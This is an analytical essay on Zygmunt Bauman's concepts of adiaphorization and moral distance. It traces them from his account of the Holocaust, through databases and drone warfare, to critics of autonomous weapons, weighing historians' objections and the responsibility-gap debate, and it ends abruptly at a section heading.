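# Bauman's adiaphorization and moral distance applied to autonomous weapons and automated decisions

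## What Bauman argued about the Holocaust, 1989–1990

In sociology, adiaphorization means making an action morally neutral, so that people judge it only by technical or procedural standards, such as whether it was done correctly, on time and within the rules. Zygmunt Bauman, a Polish-born sociologist who worked in Britain, used the term to explain how large numbers of ordinary people could contribute to the Holocaust without facing a moral choice about it. It builds on the broader idea of moral distance, the physical, psychological or organisational separation between a person and those their action affects, which weakens moral restraint. Bauman later applied adiaphorization to databases and drones. Others have since used it to criticise autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, and automated decision systems (software that makes or recommends decisions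 about individuals, such as who gets a benefit or whom an agency investigates for fraud). These applications all draw on Bauman's 1989 account of the Holocaust, much of which historians dispute.

Bauman (1925–2017) grew up in a Jewish family in Poznań and fled with his parents to the Soviet Union after Germany invaded Poland. Palmer and Brzeziński recount in *Through the Window Again* that he returned as a nineteen-year-old soldier and saw corpses still lying in heaps at the Majdanek camp. He became a committed communist, held a military post until 1953 (Poles still argue about what he did there), and then taught sociology in Warsaw until an antisemitic campaign drove him out of the country in 1968. From the early 1970s he taught at Leeds. He turned to the Holocaust as a subject after reading *Winter in the Morning* (1986), a memoir by his wife Janina, who had survived the Warsaw ghetto.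 He wrote that he had thought of the Holocaust as a picture on a wall, framed off from everything around it, until the book led him to see it as a window.

### Necessary but not sufficient

Bauman begins *Modernity and the Holocaust* by criticising his fellow sociologists for explaining the Holocaust in ways that left their theories of modern society unchanged. They could treat it as an event in Jewish history, the culmination of European antisemitism and therefore a one-off. Or they could place it in a wide class of human cruelties that civilisation exists to suppress, and conclude that in this case there had not been enough civilisation.

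Bauman argues instead that modern civilisation was a necessary but not sufficient condition of the Holocaust. People have carried out massacres and pogroms without modern bureaucracy, but he argues that they could not have carried out this genocide without it. For this he relies on the historian Raul Hilberg, who described how the civil service contributed planning, the army discipline, industry its accounting and thrift, and the Nazi party a sense of mission.

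He also argues that officials arrived at the idea of extermination itself by bureaucratic steps. Following the "functionalist" historians, who held that Nazi policy grew out of improvisation more than a master plan, he describes a series of attempts to meet Hitler's demand for a Germany without Jews. Officials first promoted emigration. After the conquest of Poland they planned a reserve around Nisko, but the German administrators of occupied Poland objected. Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the deportations, then spent a year on a scheme to ship Jews to Madagascar, which distance and the British navy made impossible. Conquest kept bringing more Jews under German rule, and the goal grew from a Germany without Jews to a Europe without Jews. In October 1941 Himmler stopped Jewish emigration, and physical extermination became the most "feasible" means to that goal. At each stage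 experts were solving a problem by comparing costs, and Bauman concludes that nothing in the rules of such reasoning could have given them a reason to stop.

Kren and Rappoport, whose study of the perpetrators Bauman quotes, judged that by ordinary clinical criteria no more than a tenth of SS men were abnormal. If both the organisations and their staff were normal, something else has to explain what the staff did. Bauman offers two explanations, which are easy to confuse because both involve bureaucracy. In the first, a person knows that the act is terrible and learns to override the feeling. In the second, the person never sees the act as a moral matter and so has no such feeling to override.

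### Discipline in place of conscience

Bauman draws on the social psychologist Herbert Kelman to explain how pity is overridden. Kelman held that inhibitions against violence weaken under three conditions, alone or together. Authorization means that someone legally entitled to give orders has ordered the violence. Routinization means that rules and fixed roles govern it, so each step resembles ordinary work. Dehumanization means that ideology and indoctrination have stripped the victims of human standing. Bauman treats dehumanization separately and remarks that the other two sound familiar, since any well-run office operates through authorization and routine.

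Bauman uses the idea of duty to explain how this leads to murder. In Max Weber's description of bureaucracy, an official's honour lies in carrying out a superior's order conscientiously, exactly as if he agreed with it, even when he has objected and thinks it wrong. An official who suppresses his own judgement therefore experiences this as self-denial, a high form of morality, and his superior eases any remaining discomfort by taking responsibility for the result. Bauman's example is Otto Ohlendorf, who commanded one of the Einsatzgruppen, the mobile units that shot Jews behind the eastern front. Ohlendorf said at Nuremberg that he was in no position to judge whether the measures were moral, and that he had surrendered his conscience to the fact of being a soldier, a cog in a great machine.

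Weber expected the responsibility that subordinates gave up to end up with a leader at the top, who could not pass it on. Bauman thought that in practice it ends up with no one. Every member of an organisation can point to someone else whose instructions he followed, and that person can do the same. Bauman called this free-floating responsibility. Everyone can accept that somebody is responsible, yet nobody can find the person. Palmer and Brzeziński quote his phrase that the organisation as a whole becomes "an instrument to obliterate responsibility". Ohlendorf illustrates this well because he was himself a commander, and hundreds of men could have pointed to him.

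### Acts whose moral character nobody sees

Bauman thought the other mechanism was more sinister because it can involve many more people. Hilberg observed that most participants in the genocide never fired a rifle or poured gas. They wrote memoranda, drew blueprints, talked on the telephone and sat in meetings. These tasks were harmless in themselves, and the killing came at the far end of a causal chain that no one required them to trace. Bauman compares them to arms factory workers who celebrate a large new order while sincerely lamenting the wars fought with such weapons.

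To explain how this works, Bauman uses the philosopher John Lachs's concept of the mediation of action, which means having someone else carry out one's action, so that one never experiences it directly. The person who wanted the result knows the deed only in words or imagination and does not feel it as his own. The intermediary did it with his own hands but sees himself as only the instrument of someone else's deed, so neither of them claims it. Lachs argued that with enough intermediaries, people of good will can do immense harm largely without intending any.

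Long causal chains hide the act, and technology can also hide the victim. Bauman's main example is the change in Nazi killing methods. The Einsatzgruppen lined people up at ditches and shot them at close range. Their commanders tried to place the guns as far from the ditches as they could, but the men could not help connecting the shooting with the deaths. The administrators came to regard the method as inefficient and as a danger to the killers' morale. They looked for ways to put the victims out of sight and adopted mobile gas chambers, then stationary ones. In the stationary chambers, the killer's part shrank to that of a "sanitation officer" who emptied a sack of chemicals through an opening in the roof of a building he did not need to enter. Bauman puts bomber and missile crews in the same class, along with anyone who takes part in a killing by pressing a button, including one on a computer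 keyboard.

The example fits Bauman's thesis less neatly than he suggests. The man on the roof of the gas chamber did not have to see people die, which may well have made the work easier to bear, but he knew what the sack was for. A railway clerk drawing up a timetable is also distant from the killing, but he may not know what he is contributing to, which makes him a much better example of someone to whom the moral question need never occur.

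The last part of Bauman's account, the hiding of the victims' humanity, returns to Kelman's idea of dehumanization. The sociologist Helen Fein had used the term "universe of obligation" for the circle of people to whom moral duties are felt to apply. Bauman says moral questions make no sense outside that circle, so a regime that wants to remove a group from moral consideration only has to exclude it from the circle. For Germans who accepted the Nazi view of the nation, depriving Jews of membership in it was enough. Other Europeans had little reason to care about membership in the German nation, so for them the Nazis used the language of hygiene. They talked of lice, put typhus warnings on ghetto walls, and finally ordered chemicals from a fumigation company.

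### Milgram's experiments

Bauman's experimental evidence comes from the Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram, to whom he devoted a whole chapter. In the early 1960s Milgram recruited members of the public for what he called a study of learning. An experimenter told each participant to give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer, raising the voltage step by step to 450 volts. The learner was an accomplice and received no shocks. Milgram measured how many participants gave the maximum shock, and he varied how close they were to the person they believed they were hurting. The figures below are from his *Obedience to Authority* (1974), with forty participants in each arrangement.

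| Arrangement | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Participant must press the learner's hand onto the shock plate | 30% |
| Learner in the same room | 40% |
| Learner behind a wall, voice audible | 62.5% |
| Learner behind a wall, no voice, only pounding on the wall late on | 65% |
| Participant does a subsidiary task while someone else gives the shock | 92.5% |

Bauman read the figures as showing that cruelty depends far more on social relationships than on character. The closer the victim was, the fewer participants continued. He was equally impressed by the last row, where participants only read out the questions while another person pressed the switch, and 37 of the 40 stayed to the end. This was a clean test of Lachs's concept of mediation. Bauman also found hope in a variant in which nearly every participant stopped as soon as two experimenters began to disagree about whether to continue.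 He concluded that competing authorities are the best protection against ordinary people doing grave wrong.

Only one more person went on to the end when participants could not hear the learner's voice than when they could. Fourteen more out of forty did so when the learner was in another room than when they had to hold down his hand. That difference is substantial, but twelve went on to the end even while holding down his hand. So distance makes obedience more common but is not required for it. The experiments also bear more on one of Bauman's mechanisms than on the other. Milgram's participants knew they were hurting someone, and many of them sweated, argued and begged to stop. They were overriding a moral feeling under instruction, which tells us little about an official who has no such feeling because he is unaware of the harm.

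Kühl (2009), in *Ordinary Organizations*, argues that Milgram reproduced, more by chance than by design, the typical features of membership in an organisation, and that his results therefore support conclusions about organisations but not about modern society at large. This does not weaken Bauman's account of the office, but it does count against his habit of generalising from the office to modernity as a whole.

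A later reading of Milgram's experiments poses a greater problem for Bauman. In *Contesting the "Nature" of Conformity* (2012), the psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argued that participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed in his scientific work, not because they slipped into passive obedience. One piece of evidence comes from Jerry Burger's partial replication, which used scripted prompts. Participants often continued when told that the experiment required it, but everyone who reached the one direct order, that they had no choice, refused. If Haslam and Reicher are right, participants were still using their moral judgment and continued because they approved of the cause. This partly fits Weber's conscientious official, who also thinks he is behaving well, but he has stopped asking about the purpose of his work, whereas the participants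 would have believed in theirs.

### The word and the prize lecture

Bauman made the argument in *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989) before he called it adiaphorization. *Liquid Modernity and the Holocaust* (Brzeziński, 2022) traces the term to the lecture Bauman gave in 1990 when the 1989 book won the Amalfi Prize, a European award for sociology. He subtitled the lecture "Moralizing Actors, Adiaphorizing Action", so he was using the verb by 1990 at the latest. Later editions of the book include the lecture, so readers can easily take the word to be part of the 1989 text. In a 2010 article, David Lyon, a sociologist who studies surveillance and later wrote a book with Bauman, dated the term to Bauman's *Postmodern Ethics* (1993), which is too late.

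The term comes from the Greek *adiaphoron*, a thing that makes no difference. The Stoics used it for whatever is neither good nor bad in itself, such as wealth and health, and Christian theologians later adopted it. Bauman preferred the church's sense. *Confronting Moral Responsibility and Adiaphorization* (Kadiroğlu and Akan, 2025) summarises an interview in which he explained that medieval church councils had to rule on new ideas that had come up since they last met. Catholics had to believe the ideas that agreed with doctrine, and anyone who held an idea that contradicted it was a heretic. Ideas that did neither were adiaphoric, and a believer could accept or reject them without sin. The comparison is useful because it makes neutrality the result of an institution's decision that a matter lies outside the area where one can sin.

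In the lecture Bauman claimed that all social organisation does something similar to human action. He named three arrangements, which Tuleikytė (2016), in *Zygmunt Bauman*, quotes in full:

1. The organisation stretches the distance between an action and its consequences until the consequences lie beyond the reach of moral impulse.
2. It exempts some people from the class of those who can be objects of moral conduct at all. Bauman here speaks of "faces", after the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom moral responsibility begins in the encounter with another person's face.
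3. It breaks the people it deals with into separate functional traits, so that no one who handles a trait ever has occasion to put the person back together.

Bauman said that, through these arrangements, organisation makes action "neither good nor evil" rather than promoting either good conduct or wrongdoing. People then judge the action only by technical standards.

The first two items on that list are recognisable as long causal chains and the universe of obligation. The splitting of persons into traits is easy to misread. Brzeziński paraphrases it as the division of the Holocaust into narrow specialised tasks, but the wording Tuleikytė quotes refers to dividing the human being. In the fourth chapter of the book, Bauman had given the example of railway managers who thought of what they moved in terms of weight and distance, figures in which a trainload of people was cargo like any other.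 The managers need not have hated anybody, or even have placed anybody outside the universe of obligation.

The three arrangements leave out obedience, including the authorization and the honour of the civil servant that took up much of the book's first chapter, although Brzeziński notes that Bauman did speak in the lecture of social organisation keeping moral responsibility "afloat". The new word therefore fits cases where people don't see a moral question much better than cases where discipline suppresses their conscience, such as that of Ohlendorf, who knew there was a moral question about what his unit did and declined to answer it.

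### What historians dispute

The most damaging objection concerns how the victims died. Best, in *Agency and structure in Zygmunt Bauman's Modernity and the Holocaust*, cites the historian Timothy Snyder's estimate that almost half of the Jews whom the Nazis murdered were shot over pits, and adds that many others starved. Shooting also did not give way to gas as neatly as Bauman's account implies. Best takes from Snyder the example of a massacre at Lutsk in August 1942, where Germans ate, drank and laughed while they forced naked women to the edge of a pit. The gas chambers at Bełżec had by then been in use for months. Best also quotes Christopher Browning on the men of Police Battalion 309, who went well beyond their orders in tormenting the Jews of Białystok in June 1941. Browning comments that these men saw their victims face to face and, unlike desk murderers, could not take refuge in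 distance and routine.

Browning's main case, in *Ordinary Men* (1992), partly supports Bauman's argument and partly weakens it. Reserve Police Battalion 101 was a unit of some 500 middle-aged Germans. Before its first massacre, at Józefów in July 1942, the commander offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it, and only about a dozen stepped forward. The battalion killed all day with no distance from its victims, and the men who had been offered the choice were under hardly any compulsion. This weakens Bauman's emphasis on invisible victims. But Browning explained the men's conduct largely by conformity, deference to authority and the wish not to leave the dirty work to comrades, which is close to Bauman's own account of ordinary people under discipline. Browning also observed that the same men were much less troubled when they later rounded Jews up for the trains and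 left the killing to others, so distance did matter to them, even though they could kill without it.

Daniel Goldhagen studied the same battalion and rejected this kind of explanation altogether. In *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), he argued that the men killed because they shared a specifically German antisemitism that had long aimed at getting rid of the Jews, and believed the killing was right. Many historians found his picture of German culture much too uniform, but he drew attention to the killers' convictions, which Bauman had played down. Bauman wrote that the SS leadership relied on routine and discipline rather than zeal and ideological dedication, and took care to weed out the over-enthusiastic.

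Eichmann is the test case because much of the picture of the passionless official comes from Hannah Arendt's report on his trial in Jerusalem. Bauman never gave up that picture, and in his later essay *A Natural History of Evil* he still relied on Arendt's story that half a dozen psychiatrists had found Eichmann normal. By then, David Cesarani's 2004 biography had described a man who became a convinced and energetic organiser of genocide. Bettina Stangneth's *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011) examined Eichmann's conversations with fellow Nazis in Argentina in the 1950s, in which he regretted not having killed all of Europe's Jews. The psychiatrists may still have been right, since a man can be sane, a good father and a committed Nazi. Eichmann's case therefore leaves intact Bauman's point that genocide does not need monsters, but it contradicts his claim that loyalty to the task derived from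 loyalty to the organisation.

Best argues from these findings that Bauman describes a deterministic world, in which rationalisation enters people's minds, disables their moral sense and leaves no room for anyone to decide. He argues instead that the Nazis had a moral code of their own, which treated whatever served the racial community as ethical, excluded Jews from consideration, and taught people to see overcoming pity as a personal sacrifice. This is a strong point, and it fits with what Haslam and Reicher concluded about Milgram's participants. Best's counterexample is weaker. Bernhard Loesener, the Interior Ministry official who helped draft the Nuremberg Laws, claimed after the war that he had thought them an outrage during every minute of the drafting and had worked to narrow the definition of a Jew. If this is true, he had clearly not lost the ability to judge, but he still helped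 draft the laws. Weber and Bauman described this kind of official, who is appalled by an order but carries it out conscientiously.

Bauman answered the charge of determinism in the book itself. He wrote that modern bureaucracy did not determine the Holocaust and does not have to produce anything like it, but he claimed that its rules cannot prevent such things and that its spirit makes them more likely. Years later, when the historian Ian Kershaw criticised him, he insisted again that modern technology and management had enabled the genocide and that he had never called them its causes. Palmer and Brzeziński, who print that reply, think critics often misrepresent him on this point. They also stress that for Bauman people always choose, and are responsible for the choice, however well an organisation helps them to put it off.

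The reply answers the crudest version of the charge, but Bauman did not keep to it consistently. A page before the disclaimer, he says that the choice of extermination was a product of routine bureaucratic procedures, which sounds like a causal claim and holds only if the functionalist history is right. If bureaucracy only enabled the killing, something else must have supplied the purpose, and he does little more than mention Hitler's objective and the party's "idealism". Palmer and Brzeziński concede that he says little about fascism or the political crises of interwar Germany, and that he never dealt properly with what historians found in eastern European archives after 1989, including evidence of neighbours killing neighbours. His account does explain well the conduct of the ministries, the railways and the suppliers, whose staff had the distance he describes and without whom the trains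 to the camps would not have run. The men who shot people at the pits could see what they were doing, so explaining their conduct requires belief and comradeship as well as orders.

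## How Bauman extended the idea to databases and drones, 1993–2013

Bauman discussed computers only briefly in *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989), where he wrote that information technology obliterates "the humanity of its human objects". The same chapter contains the example of the railway managers. A database reduces people much as those managers did, by keeping only the attributes an organisation needs.

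In *Postmodern Ethics* (1993), Bauman extended the idea to technology in general. He argued that technology breaks life into separate problems, each with its own technique and experts. A clinic deals with a kidney, a bank with a credit history and an employer with a set of skills. Each may do its work well, but none deals with a whole person. Bauman concluded that under these conditions moral responsibility cannot begin. In the book he also went beyond his 1990 lecture by arguing that technology splits the person who acts as well, since a specialist brings only the relevant skill to the job.

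This claim is too sweeping if it covers all specialists. A kidney surgeon meets the patient and knows that a person may live or die by the operation. The argument works better for someone who only ever sees the record, and David Lyon developed it in that direction. He and Bauman discussed the subject by email in the autumn of 2011, and *Liquid Surveillance* (Bauman and Lyon, 2013) presents the exchange with each speaker marked. Bauman used "liquid" to describe a society whose institutions dissolve faster than new ones can settle, and Lyon applied the word to surveillance that has spread from prisons and police files into shopping, travel and social media. Lyon's introduction also contains the book's short definition of adiaphorization, in which systems and processes "become split off from any consideration of morality", though readers sometimes credit it to Bauman.

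### Data doubles and social sorting

Lyon also supplied most of the argument about databases. He took the term "data double" from the surveillance scholars Kevin Haggerty and Richard Ericson. It means the profile that an organisation assembles from a person's records and acts on in place of the person. The records come from the traces people leave when they give a fingerprint, type a password or show an identity card. Organisations store these traces, link them with data from elsewhere and analyse them, and the analysis affects what happens to the person.

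According to Lyon, organisations tend to trust this profile more than the person, who would rather tell their own story. He adds that software designers describe their work as merely handling data, and so regard their own part as morally neutral. He says little about why organisations trust the profile more. One likely reason is that an official can check a record against other records, while an applicant has an obvious interest in the outcome. Trusting the record is therefore sensible in most cases. But when the record is wrong, the official has the least reason to believe the person best placed to correct it.

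Organisations use data doubles largely to sort people. Lyon uses the term "social sorting" for surveillance that divides a population into categories for different treatment, and he thinks this sorting matters more than the loss of privacy. One of his examples is the "random" airport check that Arab and Muslim travellers undergo far more often than others. He also draws on Oscar Gandy, who studied consumer databases and argued that such sorting produces "cumulative disadvantage", in which one unfavourable classification adds to another.

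At borders, sorting people leads to exclusion. The decisive check takes place in a database, which may be outside the country the traveller wants to enter. Lyon points out that an automated control is just as dispassionate when it turns away an asylum seeker whose life is in danger. No official has to look at the person and decide to send them back. Migrants in the wrong category can also face border checks well inside the country. Lyon mentions British immigration officers checking people at bus stations.

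Bauman wrote in *Globalization* (1998) that databases separate welcome migrants from unwelcome ones. In the conversations with Lyon he went much further and called exclusion a social death, like a death sentence that the authorities have suspended and could in principle revoke. His most concrete example is the software companies use to rank incoming calls by how much profit the caller is likely to bring. Promising callers soon reach a senior employee who can decide things on the spot. The others listen to recorded messages, and if they stay on the line they reach a junior employee with no power to solve the problem. The people who set the rules never hear these complaints. This is an everyday case of free-floating responsibility, though "social death" seems too strong a term for it.

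Lyon was more careful with the comparison to the Holocaust. He saw a parallel in the method, since in both cases officials at a distance sort people into categories and judge the process by its efficiency. But he said the effects of being sorted for death and being sorted for social disadvantage cannot be compared.

### Bauman's claim about drones

Bauman, who made most of the argument about drones, held that the most important recent advance in military technology was the adiaphorization of killing, not an increase in the power of weapons. He compared the change to an executioner's axe that once served him but now chooses which heads to cut off, while he can do little about it.

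Bauman cites a report that the intelligence gathered by the US military's technology had grown by 1,600 per cent since September 2001, and he says that operators can no longer digest it. He suggests that besides its manifest function of helping the operator find a target, a drone has a latent function of excusing the operator in advance. If innocent people die, the deaths will be put down to a technical error rather than a moral failing, as when an office worker loses an important email among hundreds of others. This argument differs from his 1989 account, in which technology eased the killer's conscience by hiding the victim rather than by supplying too much information.

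Bauman also claims that the operators could leave their screens and the results would hardly change. His own figures make this hard to believe. He reports that processing the video from one drone took nineteen analysts, and that a planned nine-camera system would need 2,000. His claim might one day be true of weapons that select their own targets, but in 2011 drones depended on a great deal of human labour.

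His example of an excused mistake also has problems. He describes operators who killed twenty-three guests at an Afghan wedding in February 2011 and blamed their cluttered screens. The details match an attack in Uruzgan province a year earlier, which involved no wedding. American helicopters fired on a convoy that a Predator drone crew had been watching. Air Force and Army officials did later point to information overload, so Bauman was right that the excuse was available. But the Army's investigator had already blamed the drone crew themselves for inaccurate and unprofessional reporting.

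Lyon doubted that technology had to work the way Bauman described. In his 2010 article on Bauman's value to surveillance studies, he had objected that surveillance can also secure entitlements. A state that keeps no records of its citizens cannot pay them pensions. He also thought that Bauman said little about how the technology works. In the conversations he asked whether surveillance might sometimes be a way of caring for people, and Kris Unsworth's review of the book quotes his remark that "vision does not necessarily blind us to the humanity of the other". Nathan Jurgenson (2013), in *Liquid Surveillance & Social Media*, made a similar complaint about the book's treatment of technology. He found it odd that the book treats drones and Facebook together, because a drone lets a powerful few watch others unseen, while Facebook users mostly watch one another. He also thought that Bauman's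 exaggerations sometimes obscured how surveillance operates.

Bauman replied that every technology can do both good and harm. Some surveillance may do good, but he insisted that the good uses do not drive its development. This is plausible for drones but much less so for a pension register, which a government sets up to pay people.

### What drone crews see

Many critics of drones shared Bauman's expectation that crews would feel little. Philip Alston, the United Nations investigator on unlawful killings, warned in 2010 of a "PlayStation mentality". In *Drone Personnel*, Edney-Browne (2017) traced this criticism to Bauman and Arendt and contrasted it with psychological studies of American crews.

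Otto and Webber examined the records of 709 drone pilots for 2003 to 2011. One in twelve had received a diagnosis or counselling for a mental health problem, a rate not significantly different from that among pilots of crewed aircraft. Chappelle and McDonald compared 670 drone pilots with 751 pilots of crewed aircraft in 2012 and found that 5 per cent of the drone pilots were at high risk of post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 1 per cent of the others. A fifth of drone personnel in that research reported high emotional distress. In 2014 Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 1,084 drone operators and found that 4.3 per cent reported clinically significant post-traumatic symptoms, at the low end of the 4 to 18 per cent found among troops returning from the battlefield.

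The true rates may be higher, because, as Edney-Browne points out, a diagnosis can damage a career, the military attaches a stigma to mental illness, and secrecy limits whom crews can talk to. But the figures measure symptoms, while the dispute is about whether operators recognise their victims as people. The researchers found that long hours and changing shifts contributed to the distress, so distress isn't necessarily a sign of a troubled conscience. An operator without symptoms may still think hard about the people on the screen. The figures can therefore be used to support either reading. Lyon had mentioned to Bauman that only a minority of operators suffered post-traumatic stress despite the gruesome detail of the video, while Edney-Browne treats similar figures as evidence against the image of the operator as an unfeeling video-game warrior.

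Testimony from drone crews is more direct evidence on that. Crews sometimes watch one person for more than eight hours a day. Brandon Bryant, who served on a drone crew, described seeing targets drink tea with friends and play with their children. He also watched a man bleed to death after a strike and imagined the man's last moments. Matt Martin, a pilot, realised after firing a missile that two boys on a bicycle had come into its path, and remembered carrying his own sister on his handlebars. Edney-Browne suggests that people who follow friends and relatives through screens every day may carry the habit of recognition into their work. This is a hypothesis, based on a small number of former personnel who chose to speak publicly. *Drone Pilots* adds some support, since it describes ambivalence among people who worked in the drone programme about whether the work was right or wrong.

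A camera can therefore create closeness across thousands of miles. *Distant intimacy*, an article on the ethics of war, treats the combination of physical distance and detailed knowledge of the target's life as the distinctive feature of drones. Drone crews see far more than the bomber crews in Bauman's 1989 account, but this does not guarantee sympathy. The crew in Uruzgan watched the convoy for hours and kept finding reasons to think the travellers were fighters.

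This evidence counts against one of Bauman's two mechanisms, in which people never see the moral character of what they do, because at least some crew members saw it clearly. It is consistent with the other, in which discipline overrides conscience, and may even support it, because these crew members were disturbed but kept flying missions. A 2010 study by Chappelle, McDonald and King of what makes a good drone operator listed the ability to compartmentalise the emotional strain of the job, a trait employers would have little need for if operators felt nothing.

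The French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou distrusted the discussion of drone operators' trauma. In *Drone Theory*, he argued that sympathy for the operators makes violence seem heroic even when only one side can die. He may be right about how the military's defenders use stories of trauma, but the stories could still be true.

### Target lists

If the crews could see their victims, Bauman's argument may apply better to the people who chose the targets. Gregory, in *Drone geographies*, complains that critics focus on the drone itself and neglect the wider system of military violence around it. Adams and Barrie (2013), in *The bureaucratization of war*, examine one part of that system, the CIA's covert programme of killing suspected terrorists outside declared war zones. They regard drones that uniformed crews fly against military targets in a declared war as just another long-range weapon.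 They are troubled by the office routine in which officials reviewed profiles of suspects at weekly meetings, known as "Terror Tuesdays", and nominated people for a kill list.

The routine also loosened the standard for killing. In what the government called signature strikes, the CIA could attack people in Pakistan because their behaviour fitted a pattern, without knowing who they were. Adams and Barrie quote Richard Blee, who once headed the CIA unit hunting Osama bin Laden, as telling the journalist Mark Mazzetti that in the early days "for our consciences we wanted to know who we were killing", and that this had since stopped. *Mors ex Machina*, by Bloomfield and Vurdubakis, cites figures from another analysis of the strikes in Pakistan. In 2002–4 five or six people died for each senior figure targeted, and by 2009–10 the number was 147. The count includes lower-ranking militants, so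 it does not measure civilian deaths, but it shows how far the strikes had spread beyond a list of names.

A signature strike is also a form of social sorting, used to select people to kill. Wall and Monahan (2011), in *Surveillance and violence from afar*, had argued that drone surveillance reduces the variety of people on the ground to a few categories that suit those who are watching. In a 2012 *New York Times* investigation, Jo Becker and Scott Shane reported that officials counting the dead treated every man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant unless intelligence proved otherwise after his death. Under this rule, officials did not have to decide whether a particular man had deserved to die. Such a crude classification comes close to removing people from the universe of obligation by itself.

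Adams and Barrie still overstate their case. They separate the CIA's programme too neatly from military drones. Gregory notes that the Air Force took part in killings that the CIA directed, so some of the people who watched the screens were working for both. Adams and Barrie also liken the officials to Arendt's Eichmann, a portrayal that Cesarani and Stangneth had undermined.

The same *New York Times* investigation makes it harder to describe the president as morally absent. It reported that Barack Obama personally approved every strike in Yemen and Somalia and about a third of those in Pakistan, because he believed he should take moral responsibility for them. In those cases, responsibility rested with the leader, as Weber had expected. Bauman's account fits the signature strikes better, because officials approved them based on a pattern of behaviour and nobody in the chain had to know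 who would die.

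## How critics applied the argument to autonomous weapons, 2012–2026

Even in a signature strike, a crew watched the target and a person fired the missile. The Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, so it takes over both tasks. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on these weapons, reported in its briefing *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that armies had begun to deploy them, for example in Ukraine. UN talks ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reported that Russia had blocked formal negotiations and that the 128 countries involved would keep talking until 2028.

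The campaign against autonomous weapons formed around *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch. Two of its arguments are close to Bauman's. The first is that people's reluctance to kill restrains violence, and a machine has no such reluctance. The second is that when a machine kills a civilian by mistake, it is unclear who should answer for it. Most of the critics who developed these arguments came to them through writers other than Bauman.

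### Who cites Bauman

Laura Nolan, a software engineer, left Google over Project Maven, a US defence department programme begun in 2017 that used machine learning to pick out objects in drone video. In 2020 she quoted two passages from Bauman's *Modernity and the Holocaust* in *Autonomous Weapons and Moral Distance*, her slides for the scientists' disarmament group British Pugwash. One passage lists Kelman's three conditions for violence. The other describes the mechanism Bauman thought more sinister, in which the moral question never comes up. She also quoted Google's assurance that the software only flagged images for human review, and an account of how IBM leased and serviced punch-card machines for the Nazis.

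Her argument is therefore as much about engineers as about soldiers. An engineer improves object recognition and leaves the rest of the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to destroying it, to somebody else. Bauman's arms factory workers were in much the same position. But events at Google fit his account less well, because thousands of employees did connect the work to the destruction of targets and signed a protest. In 2018 the company decided not to renew the contract.

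In *Depersonalisation of Killing*, Korać (2018) makes a case similar to Bauman's without citing him. He argues that splitting an operation into technical tasks gives each participant the illusion of having no direct part in wrongdoing, and that lethal robots would remove enemies and civilians from ethical reasoning altogether. He draws this from the philosopher Lars Svendsen's study of evil, Chamayou's work on drones, and the writing of Dave Grossman, a retired American officer, on soldiers' resistance to killing. He also claims that a drone operator only reacts to a signal on a screen, which the testimony of drone crews contradicts.

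Güneysu, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026), starts from Kelman and adds the philosopher Shannon Vallor's idea of "moral deskilling". Soldiers acquire military virtues by practising them, so an army that leaves its hardest judgements to machines will gradually lose the ability to make them. This goes further than Bauman, whose officials keep a conscience that they don't use at work. Güneysu's evidence is thin. The studies of deskilling mostly concern civilian work such as nursing. His examples from Gaza include Israeli soldiers who mocked the dead, and one case in which soldiers filmed a demolition as a birthday present for a soldier's two-year-old daughter. These soldiers were on the spot and seem to have enjoyed themselves, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what automation does to people at a distance. Güneysu himself says more research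 is needed to establish how much of the dehumanization in Gaza comes from AI.

### Conceptual distance and the responsibility gap

The Slovenian philosopher Tomaž Grušovnik gave the most direct account of what changes when a machine decides to kill. He starts from Grossman's claim that 80 to 85 per cent of soldiers avoided firing at the enemy in battles up to and including the Second World War. (The Second World War figure comes from the US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall, and later historians have doubted that he collected the data for it.) Armies overcame this reluctance partly by moving soldiers further from their targets, with artillery, bombers and then drones.

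Grušovnik (2019), in *Automation of Violence and the Disappearance of Moral Responsibility*, argued that algorithms create a different kind of distance, because the killer, a program, no longer belongs to the same category as the victim, a human being. Grušovnik (2022), in *Avtonomna orožja in erozija moralne odgovornosti* ("Autonomous weapons and the erosion of moral responsibility"), called this distance conceptual. He wrote that it removes the question of conscience entirely, whereas physical distance lets people kill with less guilt. He expected governments to use force more readily as a result, and soldiers to have fewer qualms about starting an autonomous system than about firing a rifle.

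Bauman's theory concerns what organisations do to a person's moral impulse, so it can apply to the people who build, send out and supervise an autonomous weapon, though not to the weapon itself, which has no conscience to silence. If conceptual distance means only the gap between a program and its victim, it explains nothing, since a program doesn't need distance to kill. For the people involved, the machine is an intermediary in Lachs's sense, except that a human intermediary can refuse, as some of Milgram's participants did. A commander who sends machines instead of soldiers doesn't have to reckon with refusal, however rare it is, and this is a reason to worry more about the people who use such weapons.

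There is a separate literature on who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that these weapons create what is now called a responsibility gap, meaning that no one can fairly be blamed for what the machine does. He reasoned that the programmers could not foresee the act, the commander did not control it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. His claim goes further than free-floating responsibility, in which someone is to blame but is hard to find.

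Other philosophers deny that the gap exists. Deane Baker holds that an autonomous weapon reflects the intent of whoever decides to use it. Kevin Jon Heller says that such weapons don't decide anything and only execute targeting rules that people have programmed into them. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, replies to Sparrow that our moral understanding of war is enough to settle who is to blame for a wrongful killing by a machine. They are surely right about a commander who sends a weapon he knows to be unreliable into a crowded town, although Güneysu points out that a court would struggle to prove what he knew. The harder case is a system that has learned from data and does something its makers did not anticipate. Even if Baker and Heller are right about that case too, they have not answered Bauman, who never denied that the perpetrators were responsible and was trying to explain why they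 didn't feel responsible.

Grušovnik illustrates how this might work with a supervisor who can call off an attack. If he calls it off and his own side then loses soldiers, people can accuse him of overruling the best system available. If he lets the attack go ahead and civilians die, he has only followed the system. He therefore has a strong reason to let the system run, even if he doubts it.

### *Crimes of Dispassion*

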